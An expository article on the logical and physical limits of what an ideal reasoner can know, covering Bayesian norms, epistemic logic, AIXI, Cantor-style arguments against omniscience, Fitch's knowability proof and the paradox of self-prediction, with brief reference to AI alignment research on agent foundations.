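# Limits on what an ideal reasoner can know about itself and its world

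## What do models of an ideal agent assume that it knows?

An ideal agent is a theoretical model of something that reasons and chooses as well as anything could. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use such models to define good reasoning before asking how well people or machines manage it, so they leave out fatigue, forgetfulness and slow arithmetic. They also usually assume that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes, and some theories assume that it can picture its whole world or know itself completely. Since the late nineteenth century, mathematicians and philosophers have found arguments that some of this knowledge is impossible. Some of these arguments apply to any reasoner, and others only to a reasoner that a computer could run or that lives in the world it thinks about. Whether an argument applies to a particular model therefore depends on the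 kind of agent it describes and exactly what that agent is supposed to know.

### The Bayesian, the knower and AIXI

The best-known ideal is the Bayesian who maximizes expected utility. This agent assigns each claim a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms that most Bayesians accept. Probabilism applies to the agent's credences at a single time. Given a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, the credences in them must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the credence in any claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Conditionalization requires an agent that learns evidence E to set its credence in every possibility E rules out to 0 and scale up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Its new credence in X is then Cr(X and E) / Cr(E), where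 Cr is its credence before learning E.

The usual argument for probabilism is that an agent who violates it will accept bets that together are sure to lose money. An agent with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation will think $75 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 a fair price for one that pays $100 if the claim is false. If it buys both, it spends $105 and collects $100 whether or not the claim is true.

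The Bayesian chooses the act with the highest expected utility. This is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much the agent prefers it) by the probability of that outcome given the act, then adding the products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it behind has one of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the ideal walker takes the umbrella.

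These assumptions implicitly require superhuman knowledge. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so the agent's credence in it is the sum of its credences in all the possibilities, which is 1. The agent must therefore be certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved.

Epistemic logic, which Georg Henrik von Wright and Jaakko Hintikka founded in the 1950s and early 1960s, describes another ideal agent. This agent either knows something or does not, with no degrees of belief, and logicians study which principles hold for its knowledge.

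AIXI is Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that learns any computable environment and plans optimally in it. It is a Bayesian agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and starts by assigning higher probability to simpler ones. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues treat AIXI as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), although no computer can run it.

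### Why reason from ideals about systems that do not exist

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, have used these ideals because they want to reason about systems more capable than any they can examine. The fullest defence of this practice comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that to be confident in a powerful system, we must understand both what problem it is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. Only the second has to wait until someone builds the system.

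Soares and Fallenstein draw an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a backward search through the tree of all possible continuations. No one can build the full tree, but the idea of it lets programmers say what their shortcuts approximate. Soares and Fallenstein think that without this idea, programmers would have had little reason to trust any chess heuristic.

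Genewein and colleagues give a related reason. Extrapolating from present systems approaches superintelligence from below, but superintelligence may turn out very different from the extrapolation, whereas a theoretical limit bounds it from above. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses an ideal of this general kind, treating an AI system as an agent with a utility function and a fixed class of models of the world. The analysis starts with all the agent's actions and repeatedly removes any that no belief learnable from the remaining actions could justify. With probability one, whatever behaviour the agent settles into is among the surviving actions, so a guarantee of safety requires every surviving action to be aligned. This is a strong conclusion to reach without running any system, but it applies to a real system only to the extent that the system chooses by expected utility and uses models from that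 class.

The chess analogy has a weakness, though. Shannon's perfect player is a coherent ideal because the game tree is finite and each position has a definite value. We can't assume that there is a coherent ideal for an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about, as a chess program is not part of the game on the board. Soares and Fallenstein say they lack even a statement of the learning problem such an agent faces. If the ideal turned out to be incoherent, a practical design would have nothing to approximate.

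### Kinds of knowledge

An omniscient agent knows every truth and believes no falsehood. None of the ideal agents above is omniscient. A Bayesian, for example, has credences between 0 and 1 because it does not know everything.

Logical omniscience is knowing every logical truth and every logical consequence of what one knows. A logically omniscient agent can still be ignorant of nearly everything else. For example, it cannot work out from logic alone whether it is raining.

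Knowing a program is also different from knowing what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box with one chute going in and two coming out. An elaborate contraption inside sends a ball to one exit or the other. A reasoner may be unsure where the ball will emerge because it does not know which contraption is in the box. It may also have the complete blueprint and still be unsure, because the contraption is too complicated to trace. Standard probability theory represents only uncertainty about the blueprint. In that theory, an ideal reasoner that knows the blueprint and the starting conditions immediately knows the exit, because it follows logically from them.

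Knowing one's own program is not especially hard, and programmers have long written programs that print their own text. Self-prediction, which means forecasting one's own future outputs, beliefs or choices, is harder. An ideal agent that is deterministic and logically omniscient, and that knows its program and future inputs, would also know its future outputs. A real agent can know its program without being able to predict its outputs, and more computing power may not solve this when the prediction itself influences the output.

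Self-trust is confidence that one's own reasoning, now or later, leads to truth or to good choices. An agent might know every line of its program and foresee every output without having any assurance that the outputs are correct. Soares and Fallenstein care about self-trust because an AI system that improves itself or designs a successor has to rely on reasoning much like its own, and cannot check in advance everything a cleverer successor will do.

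### The operator K

A small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) shows how the knower in epistemic logic comes to be logically omniscient. Zoe cannot see into a yard. If there is a hen in it, she will hear clucking, but if there is a dog, it never barks. The yard has four possible states: it contains a hen, a dog, both, or neither.

| State | Hen | Dog | States Zoe cannot rule out |
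|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | w1, w2 |
| w2 | yes | no | w1, w2 |
| w3 | no | yes | w3, w4 |
| w4 | no | no | w3, w4 |

Identify a proposition with the set of states at which it is true, so that "there is a hen" is {w1, w2} and "there is a dog" is {w1, w3}. Write R(w) for the states Zoe cannot rule out when the true state is w. The knowledge operator K takes a proposition E and returns the set of states at which Zoe knows it:

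K(E) = all states w such that R(w) lies wholly inside E.

So K(hen) = {w1, w2}, which means Zoe knows there is a hen wherever there is one. K(dog) is empty because every R(w) contains a state without a dog, so Zoe is not omniscient.

The proposition "there is a hen or a dog" is the set {w1, w2, w3}. It follows from "there is a hen", which in this setting means that {w1, w2} lies inside {w1, w2, w3}. R(w2) lies inside the smaller set, so it also lies inside the larger one, and at w2 Zoe knows the disjunction. The same holds for any propositions E and F: if E lies inside F, then R(w) lies inside F whenever it lies inside E, so K(E) lies inside K(F). With several premises, if R(w) lies inside each of them, it lies inside their overlap and inside anything that contains the overlap. Knowledge in the model is therefore closed under logical consequence, without a separate assumption about Zoe's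 ability to deduce.

Zoe also knows every theorem, however long its shortest proof. A truth of arithmetic, for example, holds at all four states, so as a proposition it is the set {w1, w2, w3, w4}, and R(w) lies inside that set at every w. All theorems are the same proposition in this model, which suggests that closure is a by-product of representing propositions as sets of states and not a discovery about rational minds. Hintikka warned in 1962 that a person may fail to see what follows from what they know, and whether an *ideal* reasoner may fail in this way is disputed. Still, *Unawareness of Theorems* describes it as common in economics to assume that the agents in a model know all the relevant theorems.

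The model also gives Zoe some self-knowledge. "Zoe knows there is a hen" is {w1, w2}, and applying K to it gives {w1, w2} again, so when she knows about the hen, she knows that she knows. She also knows that she does not know about the dog. These results depend on the pattern in the last column of the table, which sorts the states into separate groups so that Zoe cannot tell apart the states within a group. A theorist who thinks this gives her too much self-knowledge can choose a different pattern. Closure would still hold, because its proof used no fact about R.

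The model even guarantees that Zoe can trust her own knowledge. Each state w belongs to R(w), so Zoe never knows anything false. For every E, then, "if Zoe knows E, then E is true" holds at all four states, so Zoe knows it. Reasoners who come to know things by proving them cannot get this assurance so easily, as Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s began to show.

### The diagonal argument

Many arguments against perfect knowledge reuse one argument, which Georg Cantor published in 1891. Suppose someone claims to have listed every endless sequence of yeses and noes, one per row, with the rows numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The top corner of the list might look like this.

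| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes | … |
| Row 2 | no | **no** | yes | no | … |
| Row 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no | … |
| Row 4 | no | yes | no | **no** | … |

Reversing each entry on the diagonal (yes, no, yes, no, …) gives a new sequence, no, yes, no, yes, …. It differs from row 1 in the 1st place, from row 2 in the 2nd, and from every row n in the nth, so it is not on the list. If we add it, the longer list has its own diagonal, which gives another missing sequence in the same way, so no numbered list contains every sequence.

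The same reasoning also rules out a forecasting program that always returns a yes or a no and is right whenever the program it forecasts gives an answer. Let row n hold the answers that computer program number n gives to questions 1, 2, 3 and so on. If such a forecaster existed, a programmer could write a contrary program that, on question n, runs the forecaster to predict program n's answer to question n, then gives the opposite answer. The contrary program would have a number too, say 70. On question 70, it would get the forecast of its own answer and give the opposite one, so the forecast would be wrong.

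Both versions need something that can read the diagonal, and both need the reversed sequence to be of the kind that the list or the forecaster was supposed to cover. The argument fails if either condition is not met. For example, the contrary program cannot defeat a forecaster that is not a program, because no program can run such a forecaster. Replies to diagonal arguments very often deny that one of the two conditions holds.

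### Three charges against an ideal

Someone who calls an ideal agent impossible may be making any of three objections, and lists of sequences give a clear example of each.

The most serious objection to an ideal is that it is contradictory. A complete numbered list of all infinite yes/no sequences, for example, cannot exist. Greater intelligence would not help an agent meet a contradictory ideal, so a theorist has to change the definition.

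A milder complaint is that the ideal makes sense but nothing computable, or nothing inside the world, could live up to it. For example, a list of exactly those infinite sequences that programs can produce exists mathematically, since programs are finite texts and one can put them in order and skip those that fail to produce a sequence. But no program can print the list. If one did, another program could change the nth term of the nth sequence for every n, which would produce a sequence missing from the list. AIXI is open to both versions of the complaint, because it is uncomputable and is not in the class of environments it considers. Genewein and colleagues point out that algorithms can approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing, though they are impractical, but no algorithm can approximate a contradictory ideal in this way.

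The remaining objection is that some computations are possible in principle but need far too much time and storage. A list of all sequences of 300 yeses and noes has 2^300 rows, about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The diagonal argument doesn't rule out such a list, because the reversed diagonal has only 300 entries, so it differs from each of the first 300 rows but appears further down. A short program could print the whole list, given enough time and paper. Shannon's perfect chess player is also computable in principle but needs too much computation to run in practice.

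Every real agent is bounded, meaning that its computing time and memory are limited. An unbounded agent is a model with no such limits. Herbert Simon made these constraints part of what it means to decide rationally. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies his view to AI agents and suggests that the quality of a decision may have to be judged against the information, time and resources available when the agent made it. Limits on time and memory are also easier to work around than other kinds of limit. Genewein and colleagues, who list logic, computational complexity and physics as separate limits on superintelligence, observe that bounds from complexity theory often concern the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computation. They also concede that none of these limits makes it easy to predict whether a particular feat,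 such as simulating a whole human brain, is possible.

The objection to assuming that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs depends on how those beliefs are expressed. If they are built from 300 simple claims with "and", "or" and "not", a truth table can settle every question about what follows, and the only obstacle is that the table has 2^300 rows. If they also use "all" and "some", along with predicates and relations, no program can decide in every case what follows from what, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936.

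## Is it coherent for anything to know every truth?

The philosopher and logician Patrick Grim has argued since the 1980s that the idea of knowing every truth is contradictory, like the idea of a complete numbered list of yes/no sequences. This would be a worse problem for omniscience than Church and Turing's result, which does not rule it out because an omniscient being need not be a program. Most of the literature is about God, but the arguments would apply to any other being said to be omniscient.

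### There is no set of all truths

Grim (1988), in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, supposes that some set T contains every truth, then reasons as follows.

1. Choose a truth t, and take any subset S of T (the empty set and T itself count as subsets). Either t belongs to S or it does not, and either way there is a truth about the matter.
2. Truths about different subsets are different truths, so there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
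3. By a theorem of Cantor's, every set has more subsets than members. A set of three things has eight subsets, for example, and a diagonal argument extends the result to infinite sets.
4. There are therefore more truths than T has members, so T does not contain every truth after all.

Grim then argues that there is no omniscient being, because the things such a being knew would make up a set of all truths, and there is no such set.

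In *Grim Variations*, Lampert and Waldrop derive the contradiction directly, without citing Cantor's theorem. For each subset S of T, let p(S) be the truth that all members of S are true. Call p(S) an outsider if it is not a member of S. For example, if S contains only "snow is white" and "grass is green", then p(S) is the truth that both are true. This is neither of the two, so it is an outsider. But p(T) is a truth, so it belongs to T and is not an outsider.

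Now let R be the set of all outsiders. Whether or not p(R) is in R, we get a contradiction. If p(R) is not in R, then it is an outsider, so it is in R. If p(R) is in R, then it is an outsider, so it must be p(S) for some subset S that does not contain it. Different subsets have different truths, so S must be R, which means p(R) is not in R.

Lampert and Waldrop show that the same reasoning works even with trivial truths, such as the self-identity statement "2 is 2", by using "S is S" as the truth about each subset S. Some theologians hold that God knows every truth except those about future free choices. That restriction does not avoid the problem, because there is no set of all self-identities either, and God would presumably know all of those.

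### Do the truths have to form a set?

Grim's last step has had the most criticism. Plantinga and Grim (1993) debate it in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*, an exchange of letters. Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, is inclined to agree that there is no set of all truths, but asks why an omniscient being should need one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives a typical definition that does not refer to a set: a being is omniscient if, for every proposition p, if p is true then the being knows p. Mathematicians similarly prove things about every set, although in standard set theory no set contains all sets.

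Grim's first rejoinder is about the word "every". Logicians usually explain a claim about every proposition by specifying a domain, which is a set, and requiring the claim to hold of each member. Without a set of all propositions, there would be no such domain. Plantinga replies that this explanation already uses the idea of every member of the domain, so it cannot be what gives "every" its meaning. This seems right, since people understood "every" before anyone invented set theory.

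Grim's other rejoinder is harder to answer, because it replaces sets with properties. Suppose some property belongs to all and only the truths, and call the things that have it t's. Suppose also that some relation pairs the t's one-to-one with all the properties that t's can have. Let D be the property of being a t that lacks the property paired with it. Some t must be paired with D, and that t has D if and only if it lacks D, which is a contradiction. So no such pairing exists, and there are more of these properties than there are t's. But there is a truth about each property, at least the truth that it is a property. There are therefore more truths than t's, so the original property does not belong to every truth.

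Plantinga accepts that this version does without sets, but denies that D is a property. He argues that we cannot assume every condition we can write down picks out a property. If we start from a property that everything has and pair each thing with itself, D becomes the property of not applying to oneself, which leads to Russell's paradox. Grim answers that D is easy to understand: given the pairing, some t's lack the property paired with them, and surely those t's have that in common. If D is not a property, it is at least a stated condition. There is a truth about each condition, so the argument can start again with conditions in place of properties. Grim also objects that Plantinga has no rule for deciding which diagonal properties to reject. Plantinga admits this, but says that when plausible claims together lead to a contradiction, we should give up the least plausible. He is much surer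 that every proposition is either true or not true than he is that D exists.

Plantinga also argues that Grim's conclusion undermines itself. If no proposition can be about all propositions, then the claim "no proposition is about all propositions" cannot be about all of them either. Any argument for that claim also needs a premise about all propositions, so if the argument were sound, one of its premises would not exist. Grim admires this point and retreats to considering candidates one at a time, saying that for any being supposed to know everything, he will find a truth it does not know. Plantinga replies that even the arguments about individual candidates have premises that involve all propositions, and the exchange ends without agreement.

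Grim can fairly say that he only borrows his opponent's premises to show that they conflict. They do conflict if the opponent believes both that we can speak of all propositions and that every condition on propositions defines a property (or something else with a truth of its own). But the opponent can give up the second belief, as Plantinga does.

### Later replies

Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, thinks Plantinga won the debate, and stresses how much we must give up to accept Grim's position. If we cannot speak of all propositions, then "no proposition is both true and false" has no truth value. The atheist's claim that nothing whatever is omniscient has the same problem, because it also generalizes without limit. Lembke adds that some alternatives to standard set theory allow a set of everything. Grim had considered some alternatives in 1988 and objected that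 the ones that block Cantor's theorem also lose the general principle of mathematical induction.

Grim's own views seem to conflict. Lembke points out that Grim and Nicholas Rescher wrote in 2008 that Cantor's theorem is not sufficient reason to call a collection of all truths impossible. Yet in *Problems with Omniscience*, which cites that work, Grim still describes the logical case against omniscience as about as close to a knock-down argument as one gets in philosophy.

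Luna Cabañero (2012), in *Grim's arguments against omniscience and indefinite extensibility*, objects to the mathematical Platonism in the argument. A Platonist thinks that mathematical objects exist independently of us, so all the truths and all the sets of them are already there. The alternative is that truths are indefinitely extensible, meaning that any definite collection of them gives rise to more. On this view, the construction of p(R) gives a way to find a truth outside a given collection, and this causes no contradiction because no collection of truths is ever complete. Luna Cabañero suggests that one can still define omniscience without generalizing over a complete collection. Anyone who does so has to explain why a being whose knowledge can always be extended counts as knowing everything, and Grim would say that such a being doesn't.

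Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, denies that truths can be counted. Half a cup of water is still water, so there is no answer to how many waters are in the cup. Catterson thinks propositions represent the world roughly as pictures do, and that any part of a picture of a llama is also a picture of part of the llama. An omniscient being would then grasp one perfectly detailed representation of reality, with no definite number of truths in it. Propositions such as "P or Q" are a difficulty for this view because they are hard to picture. Catterson points to models in which "P or Q" is the union of two sets of possible worlds, but sets of worlds can be counted.

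Beall (2000), in *A neglected response to the Grim result*, rejects the assumption that different subsets give different truths. Suppose propositions are sets of possible worlds, as in the model of Zoe and the hen. Then there is only one necessary truth. Whether t belongs to S is a matter of necessity, so all of Grim's truths about subsets are the same truth. Adding a contingent truth c doesn't help, because "c, and t belongs to S" is true in the same worlds as c alone.

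This reply may not work for every kind of truth. For each subset S, there is a contingent truth about whether Bob is thinking of S. If for each subset there is a possible world where Bob thinks of only that subset, the truths about different subsets are again different. David Kaplan raised a similar problem for possible worlds in general. A defender of Beall would have to say that there are more subsets than possible thoughts.

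The argument that there is no set of all truths is sound in standard set theory, provided that propositions are more fine-grained than Beall allows. It does not prove that nothing can know every truth, because that inference needs an extra premise, about quantifiers or properties, that one can reasonably deny. There is still an unsolved paradox about absolutely general claims, and it affects the laws of logic as well as omniscience.

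### "No omniscient being knows this"

A different argument uses a single sentence and no counting. Let N be the sentence "No omniscient being knows what N expresses". If N were false, some omniscient being would know what N expresses, and since nobody can know a falsehood, N would be true. So N is true. If there is an omniscient being, N is a truth that it does not know, which contradicts its omniscience. If there is none, N is true because there is no such being to know it.

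One standard response is that N is meaningless, or at least expresses no proposition, like the liar sentence "this sentence is false". But the liar leads to a contradiction whatever else we assume, whereas N leads to one only if we assume that an omniscient being exists. It would be suspicious to call a sentence meaningless only because it conflicts with the existence of a being we would like to believe in. The response also undermines itself, because it leads us to assert N. If N expresses nothing, then there is nothing for an omniscient being to know, so no omniscient being knows what N expresses.

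Some logicians avoid that problem by dividing truth into levels, so that a sentence can describe only the truth or knowledge of sentences on lower levels. Grim objects that this still gives up omniscience, because if no notion of truth covers all the levels, nobody can say that a being knows the truths on all of them.

The other standard response concedes that N is true and treats it as a harmless exception. On this view, an omniscient being has to know only the truths that it could know. Grim objects that a stone would then count as omniscient, because there are no truths it could know. A defender can exclude stones by narrowing the exception to truths that would become false if the being knew them. But an ordinary person can still follow the proof of N and know something that the supposedly omniscient being cannot. The being could not even recognize N as an exception, because it would have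 to accept that N is true. The narrower ideal may well be consistent, but it does not require knowing every truth.

Lampert and Waldrop derive a similar contradiction for a reasoner that is far from omniscient but believes no falsehoods and believes whatever is provable. This contradiction is related to the knower paradox, which concerns self-trust.

### Knowledge expressed with "I" and "now"

John Perry described a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn sack, and then realizes that the sack is in his own cart. Grim imagines himself as the shopper. He might already have known that the man in the shop's mirror was making a mess, without realizing that he was that man. With amnesia, he might even have known that Patrick Grim was making a mess. Neither would have made him stop and tidy up. He then learns "I am making a mess", and Grim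 argues that nobody else can know this, since anyone else can know at most that *he* is making one. If so, no other being is omniscient, because none knows everything that Grim knows, and Grim is not omniscient either.

The same happens with time. Someone may know all week that a meeting starts at noon, but hurry only when they realize that it starts now.

Perry himself held that the shopper comes to believe the same proposition in a new way. If that is right, an omniscient being can also know the proposition without being in the shopper's state of mind. Grim replies that the shopper has plainly found something out, and that he is ashamed of what he has found out.

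In 1979 David Lewis gave a purer example. Two gods live in the same world, and each knows every proposition that is true of it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know all this, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that they may see every part of the world equally well, so they can't tell from their view where they are. He concluded that some knowledge is not knowledge of propositions. A god who learns that he is on the tallest mountain learns where he is in the world, but nothing new about what the world is like.

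If Lewis is right, his gods are omniscient by the usual definition, which covers only propositions, but there is still something they don't know. Grim's conclusion needs the further claim that "I am making a mess", as the shopper knows it, is a truth that an omniscient being ought to know. That claim is doubtful, because a being who believed "I am making a mess" when it was not making one would be wrong. Still, the case shows that an agent can have a complete description of the world and not know where it is in that world or what time it is.

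### Fitch's proof

In 1963 Frederic Fitch published a proof that if every truth is knowable, then for every truth there is someone who knows it. The idea came from an anonymous referee, later identified as Alonzo Church. The proof assumes only that what people know is true and that anyone who knows "A and B" knows A and knows B.

Suppose that p is true and nobody ever knows it. Perhaps Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on the day he died, and nobody counted. Then "p, and nobody ever knows p" is also true. To know this longer claim, someone would have to know both p and that nobody ever knows p. But if they knew the second part, it would be true, so they would not know p. So nobody can know the longer claim. If every truth is knowable, the longer claim cannot be true, so there is no truth that nobody ever knows.

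This is a serious problem for philosophers who think that truth is whatever we could in principle find out, because they do not want to say that someone, at some time, knows whether Caesar had an odd or even number of hairs. But it is no problem for omniscience. The proof assumes that some truth is unknown, and if an omniscient being exists, that assumption is false.

Any agent who is not omniscient has truths it cannot know. If p is true and Ann does not know it, then "p, and Ann does not know p" is a truth that Ann cannot know, although Bob can. She can remove this blind spot by learning p, which makes the longer claim false. The omniscient being in the previous argument cannot do this, because N stays true however much it learns.

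### Can an agent know whether it knows everything?

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, proves a theorem about the knowledge operator K, where K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E. Ω is the set of all states, and ¬E is the set of states outside E. Rathke assumes Truth, which means that K(E) lies inside E, and Monotonicity, which means that if E lies inside F, then K(E) lies inside K(F). He does not assume that KΩ = Ω, so there may be states where the agent does not know even the trivial event Ω.

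Rathke's theorem is that K¬KΩ is empty. By Truth, K¬KΩ lies inside ¬KΩ. Since ¬KΩ lies inside Ω, K¬KΩ also lies inside KΩ by Monotonicity. Nothing is in both KΩ and ¬KΩ, so K¬KΩ has no members. The same two steps show that, for any event E, the agent never knows "E, and I do not know E". This is Fitch's reasoning, and Rathke's theorem is the case where E is Ω.

Rathke takes the theorem to mean that an agent cannot know whether she knows everything, but the theorem excludes only her knowing ¬KΩ. She could also know whether she knows everything by knowing KΩ, which the theorem allows. If KΩ = Ω, as most models assume, then KKΩ = KΩ = Ω, so she knows KΩ at every state. Rathke would need to add that KKΩ is empty.

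The other problem is that KΩ is the event of knowing something, rather than everything. Every event E is a subset of Ω, so by Monotonicity K(E) is a subset of KΩ. At a state outside KΩ, the agent therefore knows no event. So ¬KΩ is the event that she knows nothing, and the theorem is that nobody can know that they know nothing. This is true but unsurprising, since anyone who knew it would know something.

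Zoe is a counterexample to the broader reading. Her operator satisfies Truth and Monotonicity, and she always knows that she does not know whether there is a dog. So at every state she knows that she does not know everything.

A better idea, close to Rathke's, is that an agent may be unable to tell whether there are events it has never thought of. Proving anything about this requires a model with events the agent cannot represent, and Truth and Monotonicity alone do not supply one.

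### Agents with a fixed set of events

Leonard Savage, who gave Bayesian decision theory its best-known axioms in 1954, did not expect anyone to have beliefs about everything. His decision-maker works in a "small world", a set of states that leaves out distinctions the decision does not depend on. The decision-maker has beliefs only about sets of these states. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs a state with rain and a state without, and can ignore the price of tin.

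The Cantorian argument does not apply to such an agent. Zoe's four states give 16 events, of which 8 are true at any one state. Those 8 truths have 256 subsets, but the model does not have a separate event for each one. As in Beall's reply, a necessary truth about a subset is just Ω. If Zoe could see into the yard, she would know all 8 truths without contradiction.

If the agent's beliefs are sentences in a fixed language, the true sentences do form a set, and the language has no sentences for most of that set's subsets. Grim proves that a formal system that can describe its own predicates always fails to express some properties of the things it describes. As far as this argument goes, an agent limited to that language could know every truth the language can express and still miss others.

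Sentences like N do not arise in Zoe's model either. An event E that was true exactly when she did not know it would satisfy E = ¬K(E). By Truth, K(E) lies inside E, which is ¬K(E), so K(E) must be empty and E must be Ω. But Zoe always knows Ω, so K(E) cannot be empty, and no such event exists. The problem can return when beliefs are sentences and the language is rich enough to describe the agent's own beliefs.

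Fitch's reasoning applies in small worlds. "There is a dog and Zoe does not know it" is the event {w1, w3}, and Zoe does not know this event at any state.

Indexical knowledge is also a problem, because a list of ways the world might be doesn't specify who the agent is or what time it is now. A theorist can add this information by making each state a combination of a world, a person and a time. But conditionalization, the Bayesian rule for learning, only rules possibilities out, so an agent that was certain at noon that it was now noon would still be certain at one o'clock that it was now noon.

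None of these arguments concerns whether the agent has the right small world. An agent may know every true event in its model and still decide badly because the model leaves out something that matters. Savage had no rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might have to rest on judgment and experience.

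## Can something inside the world predict the world and itself?

Savage's decision-maker can leave itself out of its small world, but an agent that tries to predict the whole world it lives in must include itself. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew, at a single moment, every force in nature and the position of every object. He wrote that if it could also analyse all of this, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace did not say whether this intellect, now called Laplace's demon, was part of the world, but if it is, it also has to predict its own predictions.

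### A box that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Such a box is easy to build and needs no random parts. If the demon has to enter the prediction, it will be wrong whichever light it picks. Yet in a deterministic world the laws and the present state of everything settle which light will flash, and the demon is supposed to know both. This is the paradox of predictability, which the philosopher Michael Scriven made famous in 1965.

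Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, attribute the problem to the predictor's position inside the universe it predicts. Let P be the colour that the demon enters and A the colour that flashes. The prediction is correct only if P = A, but the wiring ensures that A = not-P, so no value of P can be correct. An observer outside the universe can predict correctly because its prediction, P\*, is separate from P and A and never reaches the box. Suppose the demon, unable to find a correct answer, enters "red" by default. The outside observer calculates that P is red and A is green, and sets P\* to green, which is correct.

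The demon can do the same calculation. It can know that it will enter "red" and that the box will then flash green. But entering "green" instead would not make its prediction true, because the box would then flash red. So the demon can know everything about the box. It only fails to enter a true prediction, which nobody else could do either. If the box read the demon's memory instead of a keyboard, though, the demon could not even hold the correct prediction in mind.

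Several philosophers who wrote about the paradox in the 1960s and 1970s thought the faster calculator would win. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the demon must deliver its prediction at a fixed time before the flash. As long as this leaves the box time to react, the demon's speed makes no difference. If the demon waits until the box can no longer react, its answer hardly counts as a prediction. They also reject Scriven's conclusion that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, since a simple machine can defeat a prediction in the same way and the outside observer can predict both the machine and the human.

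When an event depends on the prediction of it, a correct prediction has to satisfy P = f(P), where f is the rule that gives the outcome following each prediction. Counting the possible rules suggests that this equation usually has a solution. Rummens and Cuypers think it usually has none, and they treat a "fatalist" device, which does whatever the demon predicts, as an exception. A device that flashes red or green can follow four rules: always flash red, always flash green, flash the predicted colour, or flash the other one. Only the last leaves no correct prediction. As the number of outcomes grows, the share of such rules rises but stays below 37%. However, real reactions are not a random sample of rules, and anyone who wants to thwart a predictor can choose a rule that does so.

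Predictions also barely affect many events. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of an astronomer calculating Jupiter's orbit. The calculation is a physical process and exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the planet, but the astronomer can safely ignore that pull.

### Is the problem computation, or the laws of nature?

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox of predictability to the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Dorst describes the resemblance between the two in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. Given any supposed halting checker, a programmer can write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the verdict is "stops" and stops if the verdict is "loops".

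The resemblance is real, but it does not show that computability causes the paradox. Nothing about the two lights is undecidable, because we can work out what will happen once we know the demon's default. Ismael makes a similar point against the physicist Seth Lloyd, who used the halting problem to explain why people cannot foresee their own decisions. She argues that even someone who could solve the halting problem could respond to a prediction of their decision by acting against it. Computability matters more in Scriven's version of the paradox, where nobody reveals the prediction and the contrary device has to calculate it.

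Ismael's explanation is that no part of the world can know the world's total state. In Newton's physics, however many past events we list, there could always be something else, such as another body whose pull would change the outcome. The list determines the future only if we add that there is nothing else, which nobody inside the world can observe. In special relativity, what the box does one second from now can depend on anything happening now within one light-second of it (about 300,000 kilometres). No signal from those events has yet reached the box or a demon beside it.

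Dorst objects that the demon might, by luck, guess the total state correctly, guess that it has left nothing out, and calculate the right colour. If it then entered that colour, a working box would flash the other one. So the guess cannot have been right, and the demon's lack of knowledge does not explain why. Dorst adds that some possible worlds are easier to survey than ours. In a small grid world with marked edges, an agent might visit every cell and work out the total state at some past time.

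Dorst prefers the solution Ismael defended in a 2016 book, which relies on a Humean view of the laws of nature. On this view, laws are patterns in everything that ever happens and do not make anything happen. The demon's prediction and the flash that follows are part of the history that the laws summarize. If the demon calculates from a supposed set of laws and the box falsifies the result, the supposed laws were not the real ones. Dorst compares the demon to someone who has to guess what melody a pianist is playing by striking a note on the same piano, which changes the melody. Dorst concedes that this solution works only if the future does not yet exist when the demon makes its guess, and that this view of time is hard to reconcile with relativity.

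In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, Garrett and Joaquin (2021) think no theory of this kind is necessary. It is incoherent to say that I correctly predict you will eat eggs tomorrow and that hearing my prediction will stop you from eating them. We can see this without assuming determinism or a perfect predictor. So a perfect predictor may be possible, provided it never has to reveal a prediction to something that will then make it false.

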